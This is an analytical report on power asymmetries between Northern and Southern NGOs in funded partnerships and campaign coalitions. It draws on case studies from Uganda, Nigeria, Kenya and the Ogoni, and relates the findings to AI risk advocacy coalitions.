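# Power between Northern and Southern NGOs in transnational partnerships, and what AI risk campaigns can learn from it

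## Northern and Southern NGOs, and how they work together

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in rich countries do much of their work abroad through organisations in poorer ones. For example, a charity in London raises money, and an organisation in Kampala spends it on a clinic or a school. In other fields, such as human rights and disarmament, organisations from rich and poor countries sign the same demands and lobby governments together. These relationships are usually called partnerships, which suggests that the partners are equals. Researchers have questioned this since the early 1980s. According to the review by Banks, Bukenya and colleagues (2026) in *Power and its discontents*, most of them explain the imbalance by resources. They argue that the Northern organisation has more money and technical expertise, so it has more say in what both do. The standard term for this is power asymmetry,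 meaning that one partner can shape the other's choices far more than the reverse.

### North and South

The Global North is shorthand for the richer countries, most of which give aid, and the Global South for poorer or formerly colonised ones, which some writers prefer to call the Global Majority. The division is economic and historical, so Australia and New Zealand count as North, while India counts as South even though it lies wholly above the equator. This report, like Banks and colleagues, classifies NGOs as Northern or Southern by where they have their headquarters. *Aid for Civil Society Organisations* (2025) defines NGOs broadly, including foundations, trade unions and cooperatives if governments have no significant control over them. It is published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that compiles the official aid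 statistics.

Classifying NGOs as Northern or Southern by where they have their headquarters is crude, since the Nairobi office of an American agency is part of a Northern NGO even if everyone in it is Kenyan. In *Strengthening North-South Partnerships for Sustainable Development*, Ashman (2001) studied four partnerships between US agencies and African NGOs and found that many of the agencies' programme staff were Africans.

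The country labels have drawn heavier criticism. Patrick and Huggins (2023), in *The Term “Global South” Is Surging. It Should Be Retired*, object that the phrase conveys none of the diversity of the countries it covers. International Policy Digest's *Does ‘Global South’ Need to be Retired?* reports that the political scientist Joseph Nye considers the term geographically wrong and conceptually loose. It also reports a defence by the Singaporean diplomat Kishore Mahbubani, who argues that Southern states differ but tend to back one another politically, especially in dealings with Western powers.

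The labels "Northern" and "Southern" don't reliably show which organisation has power over the other in two cases. The first is when the donor is itself Southern. A foundation in Doha that funds an NGO in Dhaka, for example, has the role that most of the literature assigns to the North. The magazine India's World predicts that China, India, Brazil and Middle Eastern powers will gain influence through their own cooperation programmes as the United States withdraws. Our World in Data lists Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates among the donors outside the Development Assistance Committee (DAC), the OECD's group of established donor governments. Governments outside the committee that choose to report their spending gave about $18 billion in 2024, compared with $214.6 billion from its members, according to the OECD's *About the data* (2025).

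The other is the elite within poor countries. *Global Non-Profit Chains and the Challenges of Development Aid Contracting* (Burger, Owens and Prakash 2019) describes national NGOs there as typically having city offices, government contacts and professional staff with strong international networks. Village organisations know their communities closely but lack those connections. Both are Southern, so an international board that appoints a well-connected lawyer from a capital city gains a Southern member but may still have nobody who can speak for a village.

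### One grant on its way to a village

Burger and colleagues describe a chain of three contracts. A government aid agency or multilateral donor contracts with an international NGO, which subcontracts a national NGO in the recipient country, which in turn subcontracts a community organisation that meets the people the money is meant for. The international and national NGOs are intermediaries, meaning organisations that receive a donor's money and pass part of it on. The donor at the top of the chain can also be a foundation. Foundations gave an average of $10.5 billion a year to development between 2017 and 2024, according to the OECD, and the Gates Foundation alone accounted for 48.5 per cent of it. Donors use intermediaries because they do not know the local communities, and because they have moved towards fewer and larger grants, which only organisations with sizeable administrations can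 handle.

Reports go the other way. The community organisation accounts to the national NGO for what it did and spent, the national NGO to the international one, and the international NGO to the donor. If the donor is a government agency, it answers to taxpayers, and if it is a foundation, to its trustees. These contracts need not require anyone to report to the village. The next payment often depends on the last report. In Ashman's cases, the African NGOs usually received their money in instalments and had to file reports before each one, with little say over the content or format. When an American agency was slow to pay, they had no recourse. One Kenyan partner said, "We have to know what the donor wants and give it to them."

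A Ugandan case in Burger and colleagues shows every link in the funding chain. Several community organisations used to report directly to the religious international NGO that funded them all. In 2009 they merged under a national body, which they said was not their idea. Since then they have reported to the national body, which has reported to the funder. When the national body won a grant from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that money was also to pass through the international NGO. The international NGO had placed its own staff, including a finance officer, in the national office. It refused to pay overheads, saying its money should benefit children directly. Its name was larger than the national body's on the project logo, and villagers thought the projects were the funder's own. A second Ugandan NGO, founded by disabled people to help others with disabilities, used to hold feedback meetings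 with the people it served. It had lacked the money for these meetings for three years but still wrote reports for donors.

These interviews with the leaders of three organisations illustrate a theory, but they cannot show how common such arrangements are. Wallace's *The Aid Chain*, an older and larger study, followed money from donors in Britain through British NGOs to partners in Uganda and South Africa. According to a summary by ALNAP, a humanitarian learning network, it concluded that the sector had adopted a managerial approach with no place for an analysis of power. But donors have reasons for requiring paperwork. Burger and colleagues cite an attempt to trace registered NGOs in Kampala in which the researchers, after phone calls and visits, could find only one in four. The researchers concluded that many of the others were "briefcase" organisations, which had no presence beyond a manager's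 briefcase and existed only to collect grants.

Southern organisations receive directly only a small share of the aid that donors channel through NGOs. In 2023, according to the OECD, DAC members gave $27.6 billion to or through NGOs. Organisations in donor countries received $17.7 billion of it, international NGOs $7.1 billion and organisations in developing countries $2.7 billion, just under a tenth. In 2014 the share for organisations in developing countries was about 7 per cent. The rise came entirely from the United States, which reported almost no funding of this kind before 2021 and $1.26 billion in 2023. The other donors together gave Southern organisations less in 2023 than in 2014, after inflation. The American increase may reflect a change in which organisations the United States funds or only a change in how it records the funding, and the country has since dismantled its main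 aid agency, USAID. In 2016, large humanitarian donors and agencies committed to funding local organisations directly, but by 2023 this had not changed the overall pattern.

Donors also fix the purpose of most of the money. Of the $27.6 billion, $24.7 billion paid for projects that donors had initiated, and NGOs could decide how to use only the remaining $2.9 billion. Partnership for Transparency's *Review of OECD-DAC Data on 2017–2021 CSO Commitments* (2024) reports a similar pattern for an earlier period, with 75 per cent of commitments going to projects and 11 per cent to core support, which an organisation can spend on its own plans and running costs. Total aid fell sharply in 2025, and the OECD (2026) projects a further fall of 5.8 per cent in 2026, which leaves Southern organisations competing for less money.

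### How "partnership" became the ideal

*Beyond Partnership* (Fowler, 2000) traces the term "partnership" to the 1970s, before it became fashionable. It then meant solidarity between Northern and Southern organisations that wanted the same social change and blamed poverty on poor countries' dependence on rich ones. Governments dealt with other governments and tolerated NGOs in a marginal role. In the 1980s, under Reagan and Thatcher, political opinion in the North turned against relying on the state to drive development, and official funding for NGOs began to rise.

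As more money entered the relationship, NGOs began to dispute its terms. At an international development conference that Ashman dates to 1986, Southern NGO leaders and some Northern colleagues argued that Northern and Southern NGOs should be partners rather than donor and recipient, or patron and client. They rejected an arrangement in which the North designed and controlled programmes and the South carried them out. NGO associations in Europe and the United States soon wrote guidelines on mutual respect, equity and open communication.

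By the mid-1990s official donors had adopted the term "partnership", but its use was already disputed. Hately and Malhotra (1997), in *Between Rhetoric and Reality*, quote statements praising partnership that USAID and the DAC issued in 1995. Hately, a Canadian researcher, reports that most Southern organisations avoided the term. They called their Northern counterparts donors or funders, and themselves "recipients" or "conduits". She also reports one donor official's private definition of local ownership: "recipients do that which we want but do so voluntarily." Malhotra, who worked in Bangkok, wanted to replace the term with "development alliances". Fowler kept it for relationships that meet demanding conditions, including a long-term commitment, reciprocal obligations and a balance of power, and observed that few relationships of any kind meet them. For the rest he suggested plainer names,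 such as contractor, sponsor, client or patron, depending on who really held the power.

Two 1998 surveys reported by Ashman suggest that Northern and Southern NGOs saw the balance of influence between them differently. In one, most US agencies said they had shifted a significant degree of influence to their Southern partners. In the other, most leaders of NGOs in Africa, Asia and Latin America said they had little influence in their relations with Northern agencies. African NGOs went further and described cooperation with Northern NGOs as a threat to their missions and managerial autonomy.

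Ashman gives no sample sizes for either survey and does not say whether the respondents in one were partners of those in the other. Both groups could be right, since influence can grow a good deal and remain small. Still, the Southern answers are hard to dismiss as the result of a biased survey. The International Forum on Capacity Building, which ran that survey, was a joint body of Southern NGOs, Northern NGOs and donors, according to the Asian NGO coalition ANGOC (2022).

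Ashman's own sample is small, with two partnerships in Kenya and two in Ethiopia, but it is better matched because she and her colleagues interviewed both partners in each. Both sides agreed that the projects were meeting their stated goals, but they disagreed about the relationship. Staff of the US agencies compared it to a rowing crew or the two wheels of a bicycle, while most of the African leaders compared it to a family, with a parent and a child or a husband and a wife. Ashman attributes this difference to the agencies' internal systems of financial and management control, which continued to favour the agencies even where the people involved liked and trusted each other. The agencies had volunteered for the study and put forward at least three of the four partnerships as particularly good ones, so the sample probably makes the sector look better than it is.

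### Project partnerships, federations and coalitions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from funded project partnerships, in which one organisation pays another to do specified work under a contract of one to five years.

In a membership federation, such as Oxfam or Amnesty International, national organisations share a name and a constitution and answer to a common international board. A Southern affiliate has rights that no contractor has, often including a vote, though it may also depend on transfers from richer affiliates. The types mix in practice. The Ugandan national body was on paper a union of community organisations, but its staff spoke of those organisations as "owned" by the funder.

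A campaign coalition is a group of organisations that want the same change in law or policy but keep their own names, boards and budgets. Its secretariat is the staff who run it day to day, including drafting texts, answering journalists and managing the money. Sometimes a single member organisation employs them all. A steering committee of members directs the secretariat. Ordinary members may have a vote, depending on the coalition's rules. Signatories have put their names to a text and usually have no further rights or duties.

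Findings about aid projects apply only partly to coalitions. The aid literature explains Northern control mainly by dependence on funding, but many coalition members receive no money from the secretariat. A member that dislikes the coalition's demands can withhold its signature, leave, or publish its own demands and still pay its staff, while an NGO that gives up its main grant often cannot. Southern members also have some bargaining power, because the coalition needs names from many countries to claim international support. This power shrinks as the coalition grows, since losing one of several hundred signatories makes little difference.

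The decisions also differ. A donor can hand over decisions one partner at a time because two village projects can follow different plans, but a coalition usually has one text. If Southern members gain more say over that text, Northern members must accept wording they would not have chosen, and Southern members must settle any disagreements among themselves.

The comparison is closest when the coalition or its members depend on outside funding. One foundation may pay for the secretariat, travel grants may determine who attends the meeting where members agree on the text, or the members may all rely on the same few funders for their other work. Southern members in that position have the same reason to stay silent that Banks and colleagues find throughout the aid literature, the fear of losing funding if they criticise openly.

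AI risk coalitions are groups of organisations that campaign together for limits on dangerous AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, for example, asks for international prohibitions. Because these coalitions seek rules for the whole world and collect signatures from many parts of it, it matters who wrote their demands and whether a signatory in Nairobi or Dhaka could have changed them.

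## How partnership rules give one side more power

We can say clearly whether a signatory in Nairobi had the power to change a coalition's demands only if we look at each decision separately. *Power Awareness Tool* (Greijn and Elbers, 2020), a guide written for Partos, the association of Dutch development organisations, defines power as "the ability to influence the outcomes of decision-making". Its users list the important decisions in a partnership, such as the choice of partners, the theme, the funding arrangements and the reporting requirements, and then score each partner on each decision. A partner scores 0 if it plays no part, 1 if the others only inform it, 2 if they consult it beforehand, 3 if it co-decides and 4 if it has the final word.

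A partnership has a power asymmetry when one partner has the final say on the most important decisions and the other has no comparable power over it. Greijn and Elbers locate this asymmetry in what an international NGO can do to a local one that the local one cannot do in return, such as cutting the budget, ordering an audit or ending the contract.

Adding up the scores can hide this. Suppose the Northern partner decides the theme and the budget, the Southern partner decides four daily matters, such as venues and trainers, and each merely informs the other of its decisions. The Southern partner then scores 18 and the Northern partner 12, even though the budget limits how many trainers the Southern partner can hire. Greijn and Elbers warn against relying on the totals for this reason. They consider the decisions in programme documents and contracts the most important, because partners make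 them at the start and must follow them long afterwards.

They also argue that local NGOs have some power. International NGOs need their knowledge, their credibility with communities and their results, and a strong local NGO with several funders can negotiate. But in many partnerships the international NGO still decides how much influence to give its local partner.

### Power without an open dispute

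Greijn and Elbers did not design their scores to capture hidden forms of power. In 1974 the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power, two of which need no open conflict. Dewulf and Elbers summarise them in *Power in and over Cross-Sector Partnerships* (2018) using two actors, A and B. A can win a dispute and make B do something it would not otherwise have done. A can keep B's proposals off the agenda. Or A can shape what B believes its interests are, so that B never objects.

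*Doing the 'Donor Dance'* (Nwaneri and Szent-Iványi, 2025) describes an example of each in a peacebuilding project in Nigeria. The project cost $5.44 million and ran from 2012 to 2016 in 19 farming communities that had seen violence between farmers and herders. A European donor agency paid for it, and a large international NGO ran it with two Nigerian NGOs. The paper keeps all three NGOs anonymous. One of the Nigerian NGOs represents about 200 associations of herders, and the other is a charity that works mainly on children and education.

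The international NGO used its power directly when it told the education charity which vendors, hotels and transport companies to use. It also controlled the agenda by arriving with a finished concept. The Nigerian NGOs could adjust the details but had no chance to propose a project with different aims, so nobody had to reject one. The villages had even less say. One community leader recalled that the project's staff "already knew what they want to do for us". In a campaign, whoever chooses the issues has this control over the agenda.

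The education charity may also illustrate the shaping of wants. Its staff came to see the project partly as training for their own organisation, and they have since developed its procedures for procurement and approving payments. If they now believe that a good NGO keeps its books the way European donors prefer, the international NGO no longer has to insist on it. But they may simply have realised that they needed a procurement policy. This difficulty always arises with Lukes's third dimension, because anyone who claims that A has shaped B's wants must also claim to know what B would have wanted otherwise. Asking whether the charity would keep the procedures if no funder required them would be a partial test.

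### Who can replace whom

Lukes's dimensions describe how an organisation gets its way. The usual explanation for why it can is resource dependence. According to Greijn and Elbers, a resource gives its holder leverage to the extent that the other partner needs it and cannot get it elsewhere. The African NGOs in Ashman's study had little such leverage, and when an American agency paid late they could only wait.

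Suppose a Northern NGO funds 40 organisations in Kenya and provides 60 per cent of the budget of one of them. If the partnership ends, the Northern NGO loses one partner in 40, while the Kenyan organisation probably has to lay off staff. Being able to leave therefore gives the Northern NGO power, even if it never threatens to do so. It has less of this power if the Kenyan organisation is the only one that people in a certain district will talk to and the Northern NGO has promised its donor results there.

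Dewulf and Elbers count knowledge, technology and staff as resources alongside money, and they add two sources of power that do not come from resources. One is authority, the recognised right to decide that comes with a position. The other is discursive legitimacy, which an organisation has if others accept that it can speak for a cause or a group of people. Dewulf and Elbers also distinguish between having power and using it. A funder may not use all its power, and a poorly funded organisation may use the little power it has skilfully.

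Dewulf and Elbers write about partnerships among governments, companies and NGOs, but their distinction between two kinds of power applies equally to partnerships between NGOs. An actor can have power *in* a partnership, by getting its way in decisions, or power *over* it, by determining who may join, how the partners deal with each other, who judges the results and when the partnership ends. An organisation with power over a partnership can remain powerful even if it loses many individual decisions.

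### Three Northern NGOs and the rules they wrote

Research on partnerships has paid less attention to these rules. Westerveld (2021), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, objected that few researchers had examined how organisational and institutional settings produce imbalances of power. Elbers and Schulpen, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, had done so by comparing three Northern NGOs and their partners in Ghana, India and Nicaragua to learn how the "institutional design" of a partnership affects the local partner's room for manoeuvre. *Enabling rules for advocacy in Kenya* (Elbers, Frobisher and colleagues, 2019) defines this term as the formal and informal rules that guide behaviour. For example, a partnership might have a formal rule that requires a report every quarter and an informal understanding that the report can come two weeks late.

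Elbers and Schulpen found that the Northern NGOs set the rules unilaterally and based them on their own norms, values and beliefs. According to a summary by INCLUDE, a research platform on African development, each Northern NGO used a similar set of rules for all its partnerships. The summary also reports that the Northern NGOs exercised power day to day through these rules, even more than through financial incentives. For example, a project officer can refuse a budget change by citing the manual, without mentioning the next grant.

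All three Northern NGOs were funders, which may explain why they got to write the rules, but not why one wrote stricter rules than another on the same subject. Elbers and Schulpen attribute the differences mainly to the organisations' norms and beliefs.

Informal rules were more flexible, but whether this helped a Southern partner depended on how the individual project officer interpreted and applied them, and on how well the partner could negotiate. INCLUDE adds that the partner also needed the officer's trust. For example, an Indian NGO might get an extension because its director and the officer have known each other for years, while a newer organisation with the same problem gets none. If the officer changes jobs, the first NGO may lose its extension because it has nothing in writing.

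A written rule gives the weaker partner something to appeal to, though it helps only if its terms are tolerable. Research on small Dutch charities run by volunteers, who often know their partners in Uganda or India personally, indicates that these personal relationships hindered a shift of power and that formal rules of engagement might speed one up. One reason may be that friends find it awkward to ask each other who has the right to decide.

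According to INCLUDE, changing one rule at a time is unlikely to achieve much because the rules overlap and reinforce each other. For instance, a Northern NGO might let its partner choose the activities but still use a reporting form that counts only the number of people trained. The partner would have good reason to keep choosing training.

Northern organisations have also done much to frame research on the subject. INTRAC's *20 Years on Reflections on Partnerships* (2023) looks back on a study that the Oxford-based organisation carried out between 2001 and 2004. The study came out of a partnership of ten European NGOs, whose staff first discussed the idea in Oxford in 1999. A group of Southern NGOs might have begun with other questions, though this does not make the findings wrong.

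### Does unequal money produce unequal decisions?

The common argument from resources to decisions has four premises:

1. The Southern NGO needs the Northern NGO's money and cannot easily replace it.
2. The Northern NGO needs less from the Southern NGO, or could get it from another organisation.
3. The partner that would lose less from a separation can set terms, because the other will accept them rather than lose the partnership.
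4. The Northern NGO uses this advantage, and uses it on the decisions that matter.

It follows that the important decisions go the Northern NGO's way.

The Nigerian project is a useful test of the premise about need because neither Nigerian NGO was desperate. The education charity had twenty international donors, who provided 65 per cent of its income in 2014, when its annual revenue peaked at $910,000. The herders' organisation had other funding, as well as volunteers and local philanthropists. Its director said it had often walked out of meetings over conditions that went against its policies, and had once found it unacceptable that a donor wanted all the credit.

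In this project, however, all the materials carried only the international NGO's logo, and the final evaluation did not mention either Nigerian partner. Both had accepted terms that the herders' organisation had called unacceptable elsewhere. Nwaneri and Szent-Iványi's explanation is that funding is generally scarce, so Nigerian NGOs refuse very few projects. An organisation that could do without a partnership may therefore still stay in it.

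The two partners nevertheless had very different experiences. The international NGO named the herders' organisation in its proposal to the donor, let it do its share of the work without interference and often adapted to its policies. They ran a similar project together from 2015 to 2019. The international NGO's staff attended almost all of the education charity's activities, and that cooperation ended with the project.

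Nwaneri and Szent-Iványi trace this difference to organisational strength and local knowledge. The herders' organisation had written policies on procurement and finance, which its director believed protected it. If an NGO has no policy, he said, "that is when the international partner will dictate to you what to do". The organisation also knew the conflict, had herders' trust and employed speakers of Idoma, Igala and other local languages. The education charity had no procurement policy and no peacebuilding specialists, and some of its staff struggled to understand the project's purpose. It knew Benue state but had no experience in Nasarawa, where it was also supposed to work.

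The researchers conclude that money mattered but was not central, and that resource dependence cannot explain why the two organisations were treated differently. But their comparison cannot show whether money was central, because both organisations had similarly sound finances, so money could not have explained much of the difference between them. Testing this would require adding a third partner that could not have survived without the grant.

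The case is also consistent with resource dependence in its broader form. Access to some 200 herders' associations is a resource, and the international NGO could hardly have got it elsewhere. One employee even hinted that the international NGO had come to Nigeria because of the herders' organisation. This is evidence against the premise that the Northern NGO can always replace its partner, and against the view that only money gives leverage. The procurement policy worked differently. The international NGO had its own procurement rules and didn't need its partner's, but it had less reason to interfere with a partner whose rules were credible.

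The evidence is also thin in places. Nwaneri and Szent-Iványi draw on project documents and 13 interviews conducted at least five years after the project ended. Three were with staff of the herders' organisation, who naturally rated its expertise highly. Only one was with the international NGO, so the NGO's reasons for trusting one partner and not the other are largely inferred. The herders' organisation gained influence mostly over how the project was carried out, and even it could only fine-tune the design.

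*North-South Partnerships for Health*, a thesis that includes papers by Corbin, Mittelmark and Lie, provides similar evidence from Tanzania. It examines KIWAKKUKI, a women's organisation that works on HIV and AIDS, and concludes that a large base of grassroots volunteers can balance the power that Northern partners get from their money. Volunteers would presumably continue some of the work if a grant ended, and a Northern NGO cannot simply recruit them.

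The premise that the Northern NGO uses its advantage is the hardest to test, because it requires a comparison across many partnerships. In *What Keeps Development Partnerships Unequal*, Kinsbergen, Been and colleagues compared 26 partnerships between Dutch organisations and partners in Ghana, Kenya and Burkina Faso, using surveys and interviews of 52 people. According to a 2026 summary by ERNOP, a European network for research on philanthropy, the researchers found no clear link between the Northern side's share of the funding and how equal the partnership was. We would expect partnerships with a larger Northern share to be less equal if money settled the matter.

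The equality of partnerships varied with how the Northern organisations thought about their partners. Kinsbergen and colleagues describe three kinds of narrative: negative, internally inconsistent and reflective. Partnerships in which the Northern side had a reflective narrative tended to be more equal. Northern organisations often held assumptions about their partners' skills, reliability and morality, which the researchers consider racialised and rooted in colonial ideas about who counts as competent. People can hold these assumptions without being aware of them. Donors imposed tighter controls on partners they thought incapable or untrustworthy, and strict funding rules in turn deepened the distrust.

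Equality may still be linked to funding, even though the study found no link. With 26 partnerships, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.39 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a study of this size could easily miss a moderate one. The share of funding is also an imperfect measure of dependence, because a partner can replace half its budget in some years more easily than it can replace a tenth in others. A reflective attitude may also be partly a result of equality, because people who work with a strong partner have more occasion to question their prejudices.

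Still, the findings from the three countries, from Nigeria and from the Dutch partnerships are reasonably consistent. Money seems to let the Northern NGO write the rules and keep the Southern NGO from leaving. How tightly the Northern NGO controls its partner also depends on its own beliefs and on what the partner has to offer. A Southern organisation that finds a second funder may therefore still face the same forms and suspicion.

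### When unequal control is justified

Northern NGOs have good reasons for some of this control, and would be careless not to ask partners for accounts. A Northern NGO that accepts a government grant is responsible to the government for the money. If a partner misspends it, the Northern NGO may have to repay it and may lose its next grant. The partner usually has no contract with the government and owes it nothing. The Northern NGO also sees little of the partner's work, and some would-be partners are frauds, like the briefcase organisations in Kampala.

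Nwaneri and Szent-Iványi also cite Harrison, who questions more generally whether we should expect NGOs to live up to an ideal as vague as partnership. On this view, disputes between organisations with different roles can improve a project. That is plausible, but disputes are likely to help only if the weaker side can sometimes win them.

The liability defence justifies control over the risk that the Northern NGO carries, mainly that money will disappear or be spent on something the grant does not allow. In Nigeria, it justifies imposing procurement rules on a partner that had none, and perhaps even choosing the vendors. It does not justify leaving the partners' names off the materials or designing the project without asking the villages. The international NGO could not blame the donor for these decisions either, because the donor had remarked while the project was running that it needed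 stronger local involvement.

Control should also loosen as a partner builds a good record. The Northern NGO therefore has to let the partner handle some money, since otherwise it will never learn whether the partner can. The work of Kinsbergen and colleagues gives another reason for care, because what looks like a risk assessment may be prejudice. A Northern NGO could check by asking whether it would impose the same conditions on a Dutch or British subcontractor with the same accounts and record.

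Excessive control may even defeat its purpose. *Seeking ‘conversations for accountability’* is based on interviews and group discussions with NGO fieldworkers in northern Ghana, who saw reporting to funders mainly as external control. Reporting that feels like control can still be useful, as when an audit uncovers theft. But fieldworkers who expect a report to be used against them have little reason to write that a project is failing, which is what the organisation liable for the money most needs to know.

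Specialist skill is the other common defence. If one partner employs the only engineer, it should decide whether a well is safe. But this argument favours whichever partner has the skill. In Nigeria that was often the herders' organisation, which knew the conflict and the languages, yet the international NGO controlled the design. Many communities did not continue the training on their own, and some facilities remained unfinished or unused. Nwaneri and Szent-Iványi connect these problems with the failure to consult the communities, though a single project cannot show that consultation would have prevented them.

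In a campaign coalition, legal liability justifies giving one organisation control over fewer decisions. The organisation that employs the secretariat is responsible for salaries and accounts and, in many countries, for obeying legal limits on charities' political activity. It may reasonably insist on a veto over spending and over activities that could break those limits. But it has no comparable liability for the list of AI uses that a joint text asks governments to ban, because every signatory puts its own reputation behind that list. Expertise also justifies only limited control. An expert on AI systems should be able to strike out a false claim about how they work, but that knowledge does not settle whose harms the text should put first.

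## Who chooses what a campaign is about

Deciding whose harms a joint text puts first is part of agenda-setting, which means choosing which issues, demands and wordings a campaign takes up. Northern organisations can influence this choice without writing any of the text. Funders pay for work on some issues and not others. Gatekeepers, which are well-connected organisations whose adoption of an issue leads others to take it up, pick among the causes that people bring to them. Local groups also learn what funders and gatekeepers like, and may drop a demand before anyone objects to it.

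This kind of anticipation is the hardest to document because a group that never writes a proposal leaves no record for researchers to find, not even the letter a donor usually sends when it turns one down. Like the hidden forms of power that Lukes described, such anticipation looks like agreement from the outside.

### What funders will pay for

Banks and colleagues cite two examples of funders' influence, both from 2003 studies. In Uganda, Dicklitch and Lwanga found that NGOs named shortages of food and water as critical needs while donors concentrated on paralegal training, which teaches people without law degrees to give basic legal help. In Sri Lanka, Fernando found that local NGOs faced threats of closure unless they turned to protecting indigenous knowledge rights, which are communities' claims over their knowledge of subjects such as medicinal plants.

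The pressure in Sri Lanka was much greater than in Uganda. A Ugandan NGO that could not get a grant for water could still raise the issue with its own government or look for another donor, whereas the Sri Lankan NGOs risked ceasing to exist. The Ugandan donors' choice may also have been defensible, because Dicklitch and Lwanga were studying human rights organisations, and a donor that specialises in legal aid does nothing wrong by declining to fund wells. The problem is more serious if all the available donors prefer legal aid, because then nobody funds wells. Banks and colleagues do not report how many NGOs or donors either example involved, so the examples show that donors can redirect local organisations but not how often they do.

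The Sri Lankan example also shows that a theme can sound local and still come from abroad. Banks and colleagues describe indigenous knowledge as a priority that donors imposed. Similarly, a campaign text that mentions harms to people in poor countries may reflect what its Northern drafters believe those people worry about.

Funders also affect whether an organisation campaigns at all. Banks and colleagues cite research that found unequal relations push Southern NGOs towards delivering services and away from advocacy. They add that short project grants leave little room to work towards long-term social change. Suppose a digital rights organisation in Nairobi has a grant to monitor elections and no other income. It can probably spare someone to comment on a paragraph about faked videos of candidates. It may also care about the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies, but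 nobody on its staff has time to draft a demand about them. The coalition would then hear from Nairobi only about elections, even though no funder had forbidden the organisation from raising other issues.

### The boomerang

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave a more hopeful account of what local groups gain from allies abroad. Their book *Activists beyond Borders* (1998) introduced the boomerang model, which E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises. In this model, local activists who want to change a policy are blocked, often by their own government, so they ask international NGOs for help. These NGOs get foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on whoever is blocking the change.

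Imagine that villagers object to a dam and the ministry refuses to meet them. They send photographs and testimony to an environmental NGO in Washington, which takes the material to the World Bank, one of the dam's lenders. The bank suspends its loan until the ministry negotiates. The villagers could not have stopped the loan themselves, and the NGO would have had no case without their testimony. The campaign's demand is still the one the villagers made.

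This works only if a foreign NGO accepts the request and passes on the demand without changing it much. Keck and Sikkink thought campaigns were most effective on issues such as bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially if it was clear who was responsible. A group with a different kind of grievance may have to wait a long time for an ally, or describe its grievance differently.

*Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) also describes an "inverse" pattern, in which an international NGO begins the campaign and then turns to local groups. People generally assume that ordinary boomerang campaigns represent local interests and are somewhat accountable to local activists. In the inverse pattern, the international NGO already has an aim when it first contacts those activists. The two kinds of campaign can be hard to tell apart later, because both may put a Ghanaian and a British campaigner side by side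 at a press conference. Finding out who made the first contact, and what the demand was at that point, helps to distinguish them. Campaigns for a worldwide treaty on a weapon or on AI could easily follow the inverse pattern, since an organisation in Geneva or New York can start one without being asked.

### How the Ogoni became an environmental cause

In *Merchants of Morality* (2002), the political scientist Clifford Bob described the search for foreign allies as a market in which most groups seeking support get none. He cites a 2001 survey that counted 382 violent conflicts worldwide, from large wars to disputes with fewer than 100 deaths. International NGOs can take up only a few of these. Bob developed the argument in his book *The Marketing of Rebellion*. According to the publisher's description, support goes to "the savviest, not the neediest".

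In the book's theoretical chapter, *Power, Exchange, and Marketing* (2005), Bob grants that most NGO staff care deeply about their causes. But NGOs are also concerned with their own survival and growth, and a local movement has different aims, supporters and needs. He therefore treats their relationship as an exchange. The movement gets money, publicity and access to governments, and the NGO gets a cause that suits its mission and will not damage its reputation. Because many movements compete for the support of a few large NGOs, the movements do most of the adapting.

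His main African case is the Ogoni, a people of perhaps 300,000 to 500,000 in the Niger Delta, where Shell and other companies began producing oil in the late 1950s. The Ogoni complained that the federal government took the revenue and returned little to the people who lived with the damage. The Movement for the Survival of the Ogoni People (MOSOP) led their campaign. In October 1990 the Ogoni addressed a list of demands to Nigeria's military president, Ibrahim Babangida. An addendum to MOSOP's *Ogoni Bill of Rights* records that a year later he had still not granted them an audience. MOSOP's members were in the position the boomerang model describes, with a government that would not listen.

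Their main demand was political autonomy. The copy of the text held by Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, lists seven guarantees that follow from it: Ogoni control of Ogoni affairs, a fair share of the region's economic resources, representation in national institutions, language, culture, religion and, last, the right to protect the environment.

Greenpeace, Amnesty International and other large NGOs turned the movement down when it approached them in the early 1990s. According to Bob, they found its claims unsubstantiated, too complex and too political. The movement's leader, the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, had noticed that environmental groups in rich countries could put pressure on companies and governments. The Ogoni began to talk less abroad about minority rights and more about what they called Shell's "ecological warfare". Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth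 and the Sierra Club soon backed them. These and other organisations provided money and equipment, vouched for the Ogoni's claims, boycotted Shell and helped them reach politicians and journalists in Europe and North America. Human rights organisations took notice in the summer of 1993, when the government cracked down on Ogoni protests.

So each kind of NGO responded to the part of the story that matched its own work. This fits Bob's theory well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the NGOs wanted better evidence and eventually got it. An NGO that backs a false accusation against an oil company loses credibility it needs for its next campaign, so asking for proof is reasonable. But proof would not have answered the complaint that the Ogoni's claims were too political.

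Other peoples in the delta received less help than the Ogoni. Human Rights Watch's *The Ogoni Crisis* reports that the military also put down protests in other oil-producing areas with similar grievances, and that the authorities detained community leaders there without charge or tried them in ad hoc courts. Bob points to radical movements in the delta whose sabotage and kidnappings frightened off foreign supporters. That weakens the comparison as a test of his theory, because these movements lacked Saro-Wiwa and used different methods from the Ogoni, as well as presenting their cause differently.

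Bob's comparison of two Mexican groups is more helpful here, since both took up arms and grew out of the same poverty in southern Mexico. The Zapatistas, who rose up in the southern state of Chiapas in January 1994, began with a mixture of demands. They dropped their call for socialism when it failed to attract support, and gave more prominence abroad to indigenous identity and opposition to free trade. Two years later the Popular Revolutionary Army attacked several Mexican cities, demanded an old-style communist revolution and drew little foreign interest. The comparison is imperfect because the Zapatistas also took care to avoid civilian casualties and courted the press. Still, how the two groups presented their demands seems to explain much of the difference in their success abroad.

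It is harder to say whether the Ogoni lost control of their agenda. The environmental demand was in their text from the start, so they did not invent it for Greenpeace. Saro-Wiwa chose which demand to stress, and he was arguably using the Northern NGOs as much as they were using the Ogoni. But the Ogoni's main demand, autonomy, was the one that faded abroad. By the time they were famous, some of their supporters in the indigenous rights community regretted that foreigners heard so little about it. Whether this was a bad bargain depends on what most Ogoni would have been willing to give up for foreign help, which Bob does not report.

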